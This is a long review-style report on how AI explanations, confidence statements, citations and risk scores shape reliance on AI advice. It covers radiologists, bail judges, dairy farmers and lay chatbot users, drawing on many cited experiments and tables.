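AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports a similar pattern with newer models. In 2026, Jiyoung Song and colleagues had 10 readers evaluate 100 chest cases with suggestions from GPT-5 or the older GPT-4o. A better-written rationale lowered the odds that a reader would reject a correct suggestion by 21% but raised the odds of accepting an incorrect one by 71%. One patient had a benign tumour on the lining of the lung, and the model suggested a cancer called synovial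 sarcoma. Its rationale described the position and appearance of the mass in convincing detail, and four of five readers accepted the diagnosis.

These results seem to contradict the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, in which step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists. Differences between the participants may explain some of the contradiction, since specialists have more knowledge to check an explanation against than the students and general doctors whom Kayser and colleagues recruited. The accuracy of the advice may explain much of the rest. Text that makes people agree with advice more often raises their accuracy if the advice is usually right, and GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned in steps.

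The effect of a heat map can also depend on what is shown with it. In a 2025 radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, accuracy generally fell when participants saw only a heat map. It rose when they also saw the program's diagnosis and level of confidence. Without a diagnosis, the reader has to guess what the program detected in the coloured area.

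Finally, all of these experiments had either few participants or few pieces of wrong advice per participant. The team from Johns Hopkins had 220 physicians, but each saw only about two pieces of wrong advice. Spitzer and colleagues had 101 radiologists but only four cases with wrong advice in their most successful format. Pesapane and colleagues had 60 altered recommendations but only six readers. One unusually deceptive film or sceptical radiologist could noticeably change any of these results.

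### How far experience protects

Experienced radiologists follow wrong AI advice less often than less experienced ones, but they still follow much of it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all right, to build the radiologists' confidence, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

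| Experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so a hospital that looked only at ordinary results would hardly see how much experience helped. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced group was more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, but still got more than half of the cases wrong.

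In the experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, the least experienced radiologists followed altered advice in 41.7% of cases and the most experienced in 30.0%. Saliency maps helped the least experienced most, reducing their rate to 20.0%. Even with maps, the most experienced erred in about one case in six. The study had only two radiologists at each level, so these differences could reflect individuals as much as experience. Song and colleagues found a similar pattern in a different setting, where greater expertise lowered the odds of accepting an incorrect suggestion by nearly half.

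Expertise can also reduce the benefit of good advice, since an expert might have made the right diagnosis without it. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports an experiment led by Susanne Gaube in which annotated advice clearly helped internal medicine and emergency doctors read chest X-rays but helped radiologists only slightly.

Pesapane advises trainees to form their own reading before opening the program's output, but his own experiment gives this advice only weak support. When the radiologists read the film first and saw the altered advice afterwards, they changed a correct reading to match it in 33.9% of cases, almost the same as the 36.1% when the advice came first. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis but helped little afterwards. Reading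 first does at least leave a record of what the radiologist thought, so the department can later check whether the radiologist or the program was right.

Other safeguards Dratsch has suggested include showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons and making sure they feel accountable for their decisions, according to RSNA, the radiological society that publishes the journal *Radiology*. But radiologists already answer for their reports, and the readers in these experiments knew that the diagnosis was theirs to make. Accountability may work better if someone reviews the cases where the radiologist and the program disagreed.

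### What it costs to reject good advice

Doctors also miss correct diagnoses when they reject accurate AI advice. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, calls this reaction algorithmic aversion.

The radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning made about as many errors by rejecting its right advice as by following its wrong advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases, and the radiologists gave a different diagnosis in 6% to 9% of their readings of those cases, or about 1 to 1.5 errors per radiologist. In the other four cases, they followed its wrong diagnosis in 30% of readings, or about 1.2 errors per radiologist.

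GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists. Radiologists given step-by-step reasoning rejected, on average, nearly three of its four wrong diagnoses. But they were still less accurate than GPT-4, so they could have corrected at most about one and a half of the four, and must often have replaced one wrong diagnosis with another.

Doctors can find correct advice hard to accept when they cannot see what it refers to. One X-ray in the Johns Hopkins experiment showed a broken rib. When the advice correctly named the fracture, only 64% of physicians who saw a box around it gave that diagnosis, compared with 46% of those who saw a typical example. Showing the location seems particularly useful in such cases.

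Patients in places without specialists may have the most to lose when radiologists rely too little on AI. Pesapane's column mentions another study from July 2026, in which AI support raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists towards that of breast specialists. A general radiologist who ignored the program out of distrust would lose that improvement.

### Judges and risk scores

Judges in many American courts make a similar decision. When deciding whether to release an arrested person before trial, they receive a score for the risk that the person will miss court or commit another crime. The hearings often last less than five minutes, according to Techyes' *Pretrial risk assessment algorithms research* (2024), a repost of a news report about interviews with judges.

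*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a field experiment on bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment calculates scores from nine facts about a person's age and criminal record, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation to release the person on a signature or to require cash bail. The judge saw the recommendation only in randomly selected cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) had described the experiment as the first randomised trial of such scores in real hearings.

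| | Recommendation not shown (943 cases) | Recommendation shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge released, tool recommended bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge required bail, tool recommended release | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Judges agreed with the tool's recommendation in 70% of cases without seeing it, and seeing it changed about 6 decisions in 100. When judge and tool disagreed, the tool was usually harsher.

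It is hard to tell whether the changed decisions were better, because when a judge required bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done if released without it. Randomisation partly solves this problem. People in the two sets of cases would have behaved alike on average if the judge had released them all without bail, so the unknown number cancels out when one error rate is subtracted from the other. Ben-Michael and colleagues could therefore measure the difference in errors without knowing the total. They found no significant improvement from showing the recommendation. The tool alone did worse than the judges, mainly because it recommended bail for more people who would not have committed a crime.

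*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90% of the judges it studied were less accurate than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The two results come from different courts and compare errors in different ways, so they may both be right. Together they rule out a general rule that judges should follow the score or trust their own judgment.

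Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed this literature and found that such tools have at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override them. A judge may know things the tool does not, such as whether the defendant shows remorse, but may also react to things that predict very little, such as the defendant's manner or the judge's own tiredness. Either can lead to an override, and research has not yet established when overriding is likely to help.

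The risk scores judges use are also weaker evidence than a good diagnostic program provides. One review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found that six pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a standard measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. At 0.7, given one person who went on to offend and one who did not, the tool scores the offender higher 70% of the time. A judge with such a tool has good reason to keep looking for other information.

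Opacity doesn't explain much of the judges' behaviour. Most of these tools add up points for a few facts, so a judge can follow the calculation. COMPAS, the best-known exception, is opaque largely because its manufacturer publishes little about it. But judges also override the Public Safety Assessment, which is simple to calculate, so a clearer explanation of the score would probably not change much. According to RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, courts generally cannot require judges to follow the recommendations, and judges frequently ignore them.

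The risk to the judge's own reputation may matter more. Techyes describes interviews in which a researcher named Esthappan found that judges often deferred to the score when they thought a charge had more to do with poverty or addiction than with public safety. A mistake in such a case was unlikely to hurt their reputation. Their reliance on the score depended both on how likely it was to be wrong and on what would happen to them if it was.

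### Dairy farmers and their software

A dairy farmer is a domain professional too, with long experience of cows and usually none of AI. Girmay and Möhrle (2025), in *Perspectives on Explanation Formats From Two Stakeholder Groups in Germany*, studied an imaginary system that warns of mastitis, an udder infection. In an earlier survey, 14 farmers had rated four ways of explaining a warning. Girmay and Möhrle asked 13 people from companies that make software for dairy farms to guess what farmers would think of them. Each cell gives the median rating out of 5, with the farmers' own rating first and the software providers' guess second:

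| Explanation | Easy to understand | Would trust the system |
|---|---|---|
| Short text | 4.5 / 4 | 4 / 4 |
| Rules with healthy ranges | 5 / 4 | 4 / 4 |
| Comparison with the rest of the herd | 4 / 4 | 3.5 / 4 |
| Chart of the cow's values over time | 4.5 / 3 | 2.5 / 4 |

The providers most often picked the rules as the best format for farmers, but the farmers' favourite was the chart over time. Some providers assumed farmers have no time and want as few numbers as possible, but one farmer complained that the short text was not detailed enough. Girmay and Möhrle suggest that people who write software find rules especially natural. Farmers probably want the chart because some cows always have slightly high values, and what matters is whether the values are rising.

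The 14 farmers surveyed gave their favourite format, the chart, the lowest rating for trust, and the survey results don't show why. Farmers might like the chart because it lets them judge the cow without relying on the system's verdict, in which case the low rating would not be a criticism of the chart. With so few farmers, the result may also be due to chance.

The survey extends only one of the medical findings to farming, that outsiders find it hard to guess what a professional needs. It asked for opinions about an imaginary system, so respondents received no advice, right or wrong, and made no decisions. It therefore can't show whether farmers would overlook a sick cow that the software had labeled healthy, as the screening readers overlooked cancers.

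### Feedback, liability and the ability to check

The three professions differ in ways that should affect how they use advice:

| | Radiologist | Judge at a bail hearing | Dairy farmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a mistake comes to light | Often months or years later | Within months if a released person offends; never if a harmless person stays in jail | Usually within days |
| What a mistake costs the professional | A complaint, a lawsuit or an investigation | Public criticism, and perhaps the next election | Lost milk and treatment costs |
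| What they can check before deciding | The image, earlier images, the patient's notes | The charge, the criminal record, what people say at the hearing | The cow, its temperature and its milk |

The farmer is in much the same position as the programmer. Checking a warning about a cow takes little effort, and a farmer who keeps checking will soon know how often the software is right. The farmer mainly needs an explanation to know which cow to look at and what to look for.

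A radiologist can check most of what the program used, because both work from the same image. This makes local explanations useful, as long as they point to something visible and the radiologist also searches the unmarked areas. But a radiologist may read thousands of images before hearing about a missed cancer, so feedback comes too slowly to teach anyone when to rely on the program.

A judge can check the facts used to produce a score, and an explanation might reveal that the tool counted someone else's conviction. But the judge cannot check in the courtroom whether the person will return for trial. Judges' experience is also one-sided, because newspapers may report a crime by someone who was released but don't report a needless month in jail. Judges in Dane County were still more lenient than the tool, so fear of criticism, which would be expected to make them harsher, cannot fully explain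 their decisions.

Liability can also push professionals in different directions. A radiologist worried about a lawsuit might order another scan whenever the program marks something, or might ignore a mark and later be unable to explain that decision to a court. The farmer, who loses money by relying on the advice too much or too little, has the clearest reason to get the balance right.

A hospital can partly make up for slow feedback by keeping records. Pesapane advises radiologists to write one line every time they overrule the program or defer to it over their own judgment. After a year, the department can compare those lines with biopsies and later scans to see where the program fails on the department's patients. The record would still miss every cancer that both the program and the radiologist overlooked, unless the department also followed up the cases on which they agreed. A court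 could keep a similar record of overrides, but it would not show how the people who stayed in jail would have behaved if released. To find out whether the score improves decisions, the court would have to withhold it from some cases at random, as Dane County did.

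## Lay users who cannot check the answer

A person who asks a chatbot about a bad headache cannot check the answer as a radiologist can by looking at the scan again, or a farmer can by examining the cow. They know how the headache feels but not which headaches are dangerous, and they would need the same medical knowledge to judge the reasons for the answer.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) describes two people who sent very similar messages about the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, but the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. That advice is sensible for a migraine, so the second person had no obvious reason to doubt it.

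Both were taking part in an experiment, and neither was ill. The 1,298 participants, all British adults, read medical scenarios, listed conditions that might explain the symptoms, and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some consulted one of three language models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The rest used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

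| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People without a model did about equally well at choosing care and better at naming a relevant condition, with 1.76 times the odds.

Part of the trouble was that people left out information the model needed. This happened in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely. People also struggled to pick out the good suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions people then listed themselves, 38.7% were relevant, which is little better than picking from the models' suggestions at random. With newer models, users may get better questions and fewer bad suggestions, but they will have no more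 medical knowledge for judging those suggestions.

Lay users who cannot check an answer have to judge its reliability by its source, its stated limits, the system's past performance and who provides the system.

### Trust in the answer, the product and the company

Suppose the chatbot tells the person with the headache that it is probably a migraine. Trusting the answer means believing that it is right about this headache. Trusting the product means believing that the chatbot usually gives sound advice on such questions and recognises emergencies. Trusting the company means believing that it tests the chatbot properly, admits faults and keeps health data private.

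Users need different evidence to trust an answer, the product that gave it, and the company that sells the product. A second opinion helps them judge the answer, test results help them judge the product, and past conduct helps them judge the company. An honest company can sell a chatbot that gives bad advice about headaches, and even a chatbot that usually gives good advice about them can be wrong in a particular case. Of the three, most users know the product best because they use it for emails and recipes, but they learn very little from that about how well it handles questions about headaches.

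In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) measured trust in the advice separately from trust in its source. In July 2025, they showed 1,502 American adults conversations in which a fictional patient got advice from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. Participants rated the credibility of the advice after each conversation and the competence of the source at the end.

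| | Human nurse | "AI nurse" | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the advice (out of 5) | 3.53 | 3.13 | 3.21 |
| Competence of the source (out of 7) | 5.6 | 4.82 | 4.88 |

Describing the AI nurse as a medical specialist gave it no advantage over ChatGPT. The content of the advice mattered about as much as its source. In a conversation about diet, participants who saw accurate but surprising advice rated it 0.20 points lower than other participants rated advice that fitted common sense. In a conversation about chest discomfort, the difference was 0.48 points.

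Common sense is a poor guide to whether an answer is right. In the chest scenario, the surprising advice was to treat acid reflux because a heart attack was unlikely, and a patient who rejected it would have gone to hospital unnecessarily. With the bleed around the brain, the wrong advice sounded sensible. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* mentions a ChatGPT user who followed advice on eating less salt, an ordinary aim, and was hospitalized with bromism (bromide poisoning).

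### Plain-language reasons

When a chatbot explains its answer in plain language, users can compare the answer with what they already know and may notice that the chatbot has misunderstood the question. These explanations fail when they make wrong answers more convincing as well as right ones.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 American adults. Each answered eight hard yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional chatbot called Theta offered an answer to each, and half of its answers were wrong. Some came with a paragraph of explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither. The table gives the share of people who agreed with Theta:

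| | Neither | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Theta wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Without any support, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. The researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong on their own, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible. Adding an explanation raised agreement with both right and wrong answers.

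Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When Theta was wrong, 65.3% of people who saw only an answer wanted to ask one, compared with 27.6% of those who also saw an explanation. Follow-up questions may not be much of a safeguard, though. In an earlier study of 16 people using ChatGPT, Kim and colleagues encouraged them to question its answers further. People became more confident in 19 of 47 cases but changed their answer in only three.

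A chatbot can also argue against its own answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, which few of them could solve. Each person saw eight AI answers, half of them wrong, in one of five formats:

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
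|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| Model's step-by-step reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |

Hearing both sides reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most, and people still accepted more right answers than they did with no explanation. But with only 25 people per format, the drop from 54.2% to 46.9% is about seven decisions and could easily be due to chance. Palod and colleagues also conclude that step-by-step reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is correct. Their figures support this only for the one-sided argument, since people accepted wrong answers about as often with the reasoning as without it.

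People were poor judges of which explanations showed how the AI had reached its answer. The model that solved the problems produced the step-by-step reasoning as it worked, and a different model wrote the one-sided argument afterwards. Yet people found the argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, and the reasoning in only 56.5%.

An explanation can win people over even if it contains no information. In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask people at a photocopier to let them go first. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% agreed when given no reason and 93% agreed when given the empty reason "because I have to make copies". When the person had 20 pages, the empty reason made no difference. In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues tested such "placebic" explanations with 30 people and a program that recommended food,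 and found that they produced about as much trust as real ones.

These experiments are small and old, and the photocopier result suggests that people may pay more attention when more is at stake. They are still a reason to test real explanations against empty ones. If both raise trust equally, the content of the real explanation did not cause the increase.

### Citations

A citation lets a user check a claim outside the chatbot. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, sources were the only addition that made people agree more with right answers and clearly less with wrong ones.

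Whether sources should come with an explanation depends on how accurate the chatbot is. When Theta was right, people who saw both sources and an explanation answered correctly 6.5 percentage points more often than those who saw sources alone. When it was wrong, they answered correctly 8.7 points less often. If those rates held for other chatbots, showing both would produce more correct answers for any chatbot that is right more than 57% of the time. But if following a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, sources alone would be better even for a chatbot that is right 90% of the time.

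Most of the 308 participants (189) never opened a source, and only 45 opened one every time they could. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly only 37.0% of the time, even though the researchers had found the sources to be real and relevant. Those who had links but didn't click answered correctly 24.2% of the time. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, and they took about twice as long.

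Some participants took the mere presence of links as a sign of credibility. That is risky because a chatbot can cite a page that does not support its claim or does not exist. In the American court case *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers submitted judicial decisions that an AI system had invented. Lawyers know how to look up a case, but a person with a headache may not understand a medical article even if it supports the chatbot's answer.

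Chatbots also often mention evidence without linking to it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges between people and chatbots from 2023 to 2025. Among answers that made a checkable claim or recommendation, 31.9% referred to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% included a web address. Some records may have lost links that users saw, so the real gap may be smaller. Users questioned or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these exchanges, but the records cannot show how many users checked it elsewhere.

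Putting the evidence next to the answer may help. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes a fact-checking experiment in which people had the evidence documents close at hand. Explanations did not increase over-reliance, and people's comments suggest that they often used the documents to spot persuasive but misleading explanations. The need for sources depends on the question. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) found that naming sources raised trust more than other kinds of explanation for factual and technical questions, but people largely ignored sources for subjective ones.

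### Confidence statements

A statement of confidence lets a user decide which answers to check, but only if it is accurate and the user notices it. People seem to miss hints of uncertainty in a chatbot's wording. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 conversations about common symptoms, with some answers worded confidently and others tentatively. On average, participants rated the confident answers 4.9 out of 7 for how confident they sounded, and the tentative ones 5.0.

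One tentative answer said that a headache with disturbed vision was "probably just eye strain or dehydration". The researchers had classified it as inaccurate, but 35.7% of participants thought it was accurate. The conversations differed in more than tone, and everyone saw them in the same order, so the study cannot isolate the effect of tone.

More explicit signals have had mixed results. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites experiments in which highlighting uncertain words reduced over-reliance but often slowed people down and did not reliably help them follow the right answers and reject the wrong ones.

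Even an accurate probability can mislead someone who doesn't know how to act on it. Suppose a person has a headache, and missing a bleed around the brain would do 1,000 times as much harm as an unnecessary trip to hospital. They should then go if the chance of a bleed is above 1 in 1,000. A chatbot's answer that the headache is 99% likely to be a migraine sounds reassuring, but the chance of a bleed could be as high as the remaining 1%, which is ten times the threshold for going. The user needs advice on what to do at that level of risk as well as the percentage.

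### Usage limits

Stating a system's limits lets users see which questions it can't safely answer. End-users in the survey by Smith and colleagues wanted such statements much more for a headache than for a geography question. But many stated limits are too general to help users decide which answers to doubt. *Expert evaluation of GPT-4o and Gemini responses to patient questions* notes that both chatbots displayed the warning "I may make mistakes", which applies equally to every answer.

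Denecke and Gabarron found no consistent pattern when they asked people whether they would seek a second opinion. Between 50% and 89% said they would after answers with a disclaimer, and between 41% and 88% after answers without one. The wording of the disclaimers and the accuracy of the advice both varied, so this is weak evidence for or against disclaimers. *PaperTrail* cites a controlled experiment suggesting that simple disclaimers that stay on the screen can be effective.

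A stated limit on an AI's answer is probably more useful if it is specific to the user's symptom and includes what to do. Users can learn what to check for and how to respond from "Call an ambulance if the chest pain spreads to your arm", but not from "this is not medical advice".

### Visible inconsistencies

People can sometimes notice a contradiction without knowing the subject. Three of the 12 explanations Kim and colleagues used for Theta's wrong answers contained contradictions. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at roughly half.

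Most people agreed with the wrong answer even when its explanation contradicted itself (69.7%, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent). The researchers had not planted the contradictions, so the difference may partly reflect the three questions where they occurred. Contradictions are also harder to find in a long technical answer, and the other nine wrong explanations didn't contain any.

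A user can check for contradictions by asking the same question again in a new conversation. If either of the two people with symptoms of a bleed had seen both replies, they would have had good reason to worry. But matching answers prove much less, since a chatbot can make the same mistake twice.

### When understanding lowers trust

A good explanation of a bad system should make people trust the system less. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 818 people, most of whom had no expertise in machine learning. Participants saw seven decisions by a model that recommended whether to grant a loan. The model was biased, approving 24% of men and 1.4% of women in one test. Two of the applicants were identical except for their sex, and the model approved only one of them.

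Different groups saw the decisions through different explanation tools, including LIME and SHAP. After each decision, participants answered questions about what the model had done and why, whether it was fair, and how much they trusted it "to approve or deny a loan" for themselves and for others. People who understood the model better tended to trust it less, with a modest correlation of −0.28. Understanding no longer predicted trust once the researchers controlled for how biased people thought the model was, so people seem to have lost trust because they noticed the discrimination.

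Further experiments changed one thing at a time:

| Change | Effect on perceived bias | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Showing each factor's influence explicitly | Up (0.22) | Down (0.26) |
| Replacing the model with a fairer one | Down (0.33) | Up (0.44) |
| Adding charts that made the bias harder to notice | Down (0.27) | Up (0.20) |

The numbers are effect sizes in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. Trust rose when the model was made fairer. This comparison is close to the test that Jacovi and Miller's definition of warranted trust suggests, which is whether trust changes when the system does. But trust also rose when the charts merely hid the bias. A bank that judged explanations by how much trust they produced would count both changes as improvements, although hiding the bias left its women applicants no better off.

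People also trusted the model much more when they thought it would give them a loan. Some distrusted even the fairer model because its listed inputs included sex or age, so lower trust is not always a sign of better understanding.

### What public surveys can tell a designer

Surveys of public trust usually ask about AI in general, and the result depends heavily on the question. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, published in 2025, asked roughly 13,500 hospital patients four questions about trust:

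| What patients expressed trust or confidence in | Share |
|---|---|
| AI improving health care | 48.5% |
| AI providing reliable health information | 43.9% |
| AI providing accurate information about their diagnosis | 43.6% |
| AI providing accurate information about their response to treatment | 41.8% |

On the first question, 51.4% of men and 45.0% of women agreed. The survey by Landrum and colleagues was closer to a real decision. Respondents rated whether a particular patient should "take the advice given by" a named source, from 1 (definitely no) to 4 (definitely yes). The averages were 3.36 for the human nurse and 3.22 for ChatGPT. One survey suggests that most patients don't trust AI's health information, while the other suggests that most people would let a patient follow it. Both could be right, since the respondents and questions differed.

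A national figure for "trust in AI" is even less specific. It combines answers from people thinking of chatbots, self-driving cars and job losses. Whether 44% is too much trust or too little depends on how good the systems are, which the figure doesn't measure. The designer of a symptom checker needs to know how many people with a dangerous headache go to hospital after using it, and how many with a harmless one stay at home.

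### Whether lay users should judge explanations at all

Lay users are so bad at telling good explanations from bad ones that some researchers would no longer rely on them to do it. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that explaining an opaque model usually means building a second, simpler model of it. They reason that the simpler model can't match the original exactly, because the original would then no longer be opaque. The explanation is therefore wrong somewhere, and users can't tell where. They would instead have qualified experts check a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify it on the user's behalf.

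This argument is persuasive for the product as a whole. Nobody expects passengers to inspect an aircraft engine, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that an explanation can make lay users worse at checking a system than no explanation would. But certifying a chatbot does not show that a particular answer is right. The person with the headache still has to decide whether to go to hospital tonight, and the chatbot's only information about the case is what that person has typed. Bean and colleagues found that models' high scores on medical exam questions did not predict how well people did when using them, so experts would have to test the chatbot with ordinary users before certifying it.

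In *Trust and verification in AI-enabled physician chatbots for chronic disease management*, 19 people wrote that a chatbot helped them judge how urgent their condition was or whether to seek treatment, and 23 wrote that a chatbot should never replace a professional diagnosis. According to *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, people rarely sided with the AI when its answer differed from their doctor's, and most asked for clarification or saw another doctor.

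That protects only those who see a doctor and mention what the chatbot told them. Someone who stays in a dark room because a chatbot suggested it may never hear a doctor disagree. In *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases*, a 2026 survey of 115 people, 78.3% had not discussed AI-generated information with a health professional.

Lay users know their own symptoms, so a useful explanation would list the symptoms that would change the advice. For example, a medical chatbot could tell a user that their headache sounds like a migraine, but would need emergency care if it became severe within a minute or came with a stiff neck. The user can check for both signs without knowing any medicine or how the model works. Researchers would still have to test whether people notice such a warning and act on it.

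Orson Xu of Columbia University, who led an experiment on how laypeople and doctors judge skin images with AI, suggests a similar role for chatbots in less urgent cases. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, he says a health chatbot should sometimes tell people plainly not to rely on its answer. He says it should also help them prepare a list for their appointment of what they noticed, learned and still want to ask.

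## Giving experts and laypeople the same explanation

Radiologists and laypeople seem to respond differently to explanations, but the experiments on them used different AI systems and asked different questions, so some of the difference may have nothing to do with the audience. Xu, Hu and colleagues came closer to a direct comparison in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025). They showed laypeople, medical students and primary care physicians photos of skin, with the same four ways of presenting an AI system's diagnosis. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. The preprint has the more detailed figures, and the main ones match those in a news report on the published version, Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026).

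### Three groups and four displays

The 623 laypeople had to decide whether each of 12 photos showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. They first read a guide to the warning signs, such as an uneven shape or several colours. Half of the photos showed melanomas. The AI was right about exactly 10 of each person's 12 photos (83.3%), close to its normal accuracy.

The 153 physicians had a harder task. They typed up to three possible diagnoses for each photo, with no shortlist to choose from. A group of 320 medical students did the same task. Most of the photos showed one of four conditions, including Lyme disease and a rare skin lymphoma, and the AI correctly diagnosed four photos in five.

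Each person saw one of four displays throughout:

- a bare prediction with the AI's level of confidence;
- a saliency map;
- three similar photos with the same diagnosis as the prediction;
- a written explanation in short bullet points.

One system made the diagnoses, and GPT-4V, a language model that can also process images, wrote the explanations. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4V each diagnosis, right or wrong, and asked for the reasons. The explanations were therefore arguments for the diagnosis and did not necessarily reflect how the first system had reached it. In one case, the first system mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V gave the mole's asymmetry as the reason.

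The groups received the same kind of explanation in different words. Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4V to write for a layperson in one task and for a doctor with basic knowledge of dermatology in the other.

### What laypeople gained and lost

Laypeople who first answered alone were right 69.7% of the time. Their accuracy rose to 75.8% once they saw the AI's advice. The table shows the change in percentage points for each display:

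| Display | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Saliency map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photos | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The displays that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. One would expect this if explanations made people follow the AI more often without helping them tell good advice from bad.

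The evidence for this pattern is weaker than the table suggests, because each person saw only two wrong predictions. The gap between the effects of right and wrong advice was 34.5 points with written explanations and 23.2 with the bare prediction, a significant difference (p = 0.032). Taken separately, neither the larger gain from right advice (p = 0.183) nor the larger loss from wrong advice (p = 0.108) was significant.

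Laypeople also benefited from poor written explanations. Three dermatologists rated every explanation for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, text raised laypeople's accuracy by 9 to 12 points more than saliency maps or similar photos did. The quality of the reasons cannot have persuaded them.

### How accurate the AI has to be

The following calculation, which is not from Xu and colleagues, assumes that the gains and losses would stay the same if the AI were more or less accurate. With an AI that is right 83.3% of the time, the formula for joint accuracy gives written explanations a net gain of 0.833 × 13.4 − 0.167 × 21.1, or about 7.7 points, which agrees with the overall gain in the table.

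Compared with the bare prediction, written explanations add 4.8 points when the AI is right and cost 6.5 points when it is wrong. If *a* is the AI's accuracy, they lead to more correct answers only if:

a × 4.8 > (1 − a) × 6.5

Laypeople do better with written explanations than with the bare prediction when the AI is right more than about 57.5% of the time. But the AI has to be right about 61% of the time before written explanations beat working alone, and about 63% before the bare prediction does. So if all mistakes are equally bad, written explanations are the better choice whenever the AI is accurate enough to help these laypeople.

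Of course, missing a melanoma is much worse than seeing a doctor about a harmless mole. Suppose that every extra mistake caused by written explanations is a missed melanoma, and that every extra correct answer spares someone an unnecessary visit. The AI then has to be much more accurate before written explanations are worth having:

| Harm of a missed melanoma, compared with an unnecessary visit | AI accuracy needed |
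|---|---|
| Equal | 57.5% |
| Twice as bad | 73.0% |
| Five times as bad | 87.1% |
| Ten times as bad | 93.1% |

At the experiment's accuracy of 83.3%, the prediction alone is the better choice if a missed melanoma is more than about 3.7 times as bad as an unnecessary visit.

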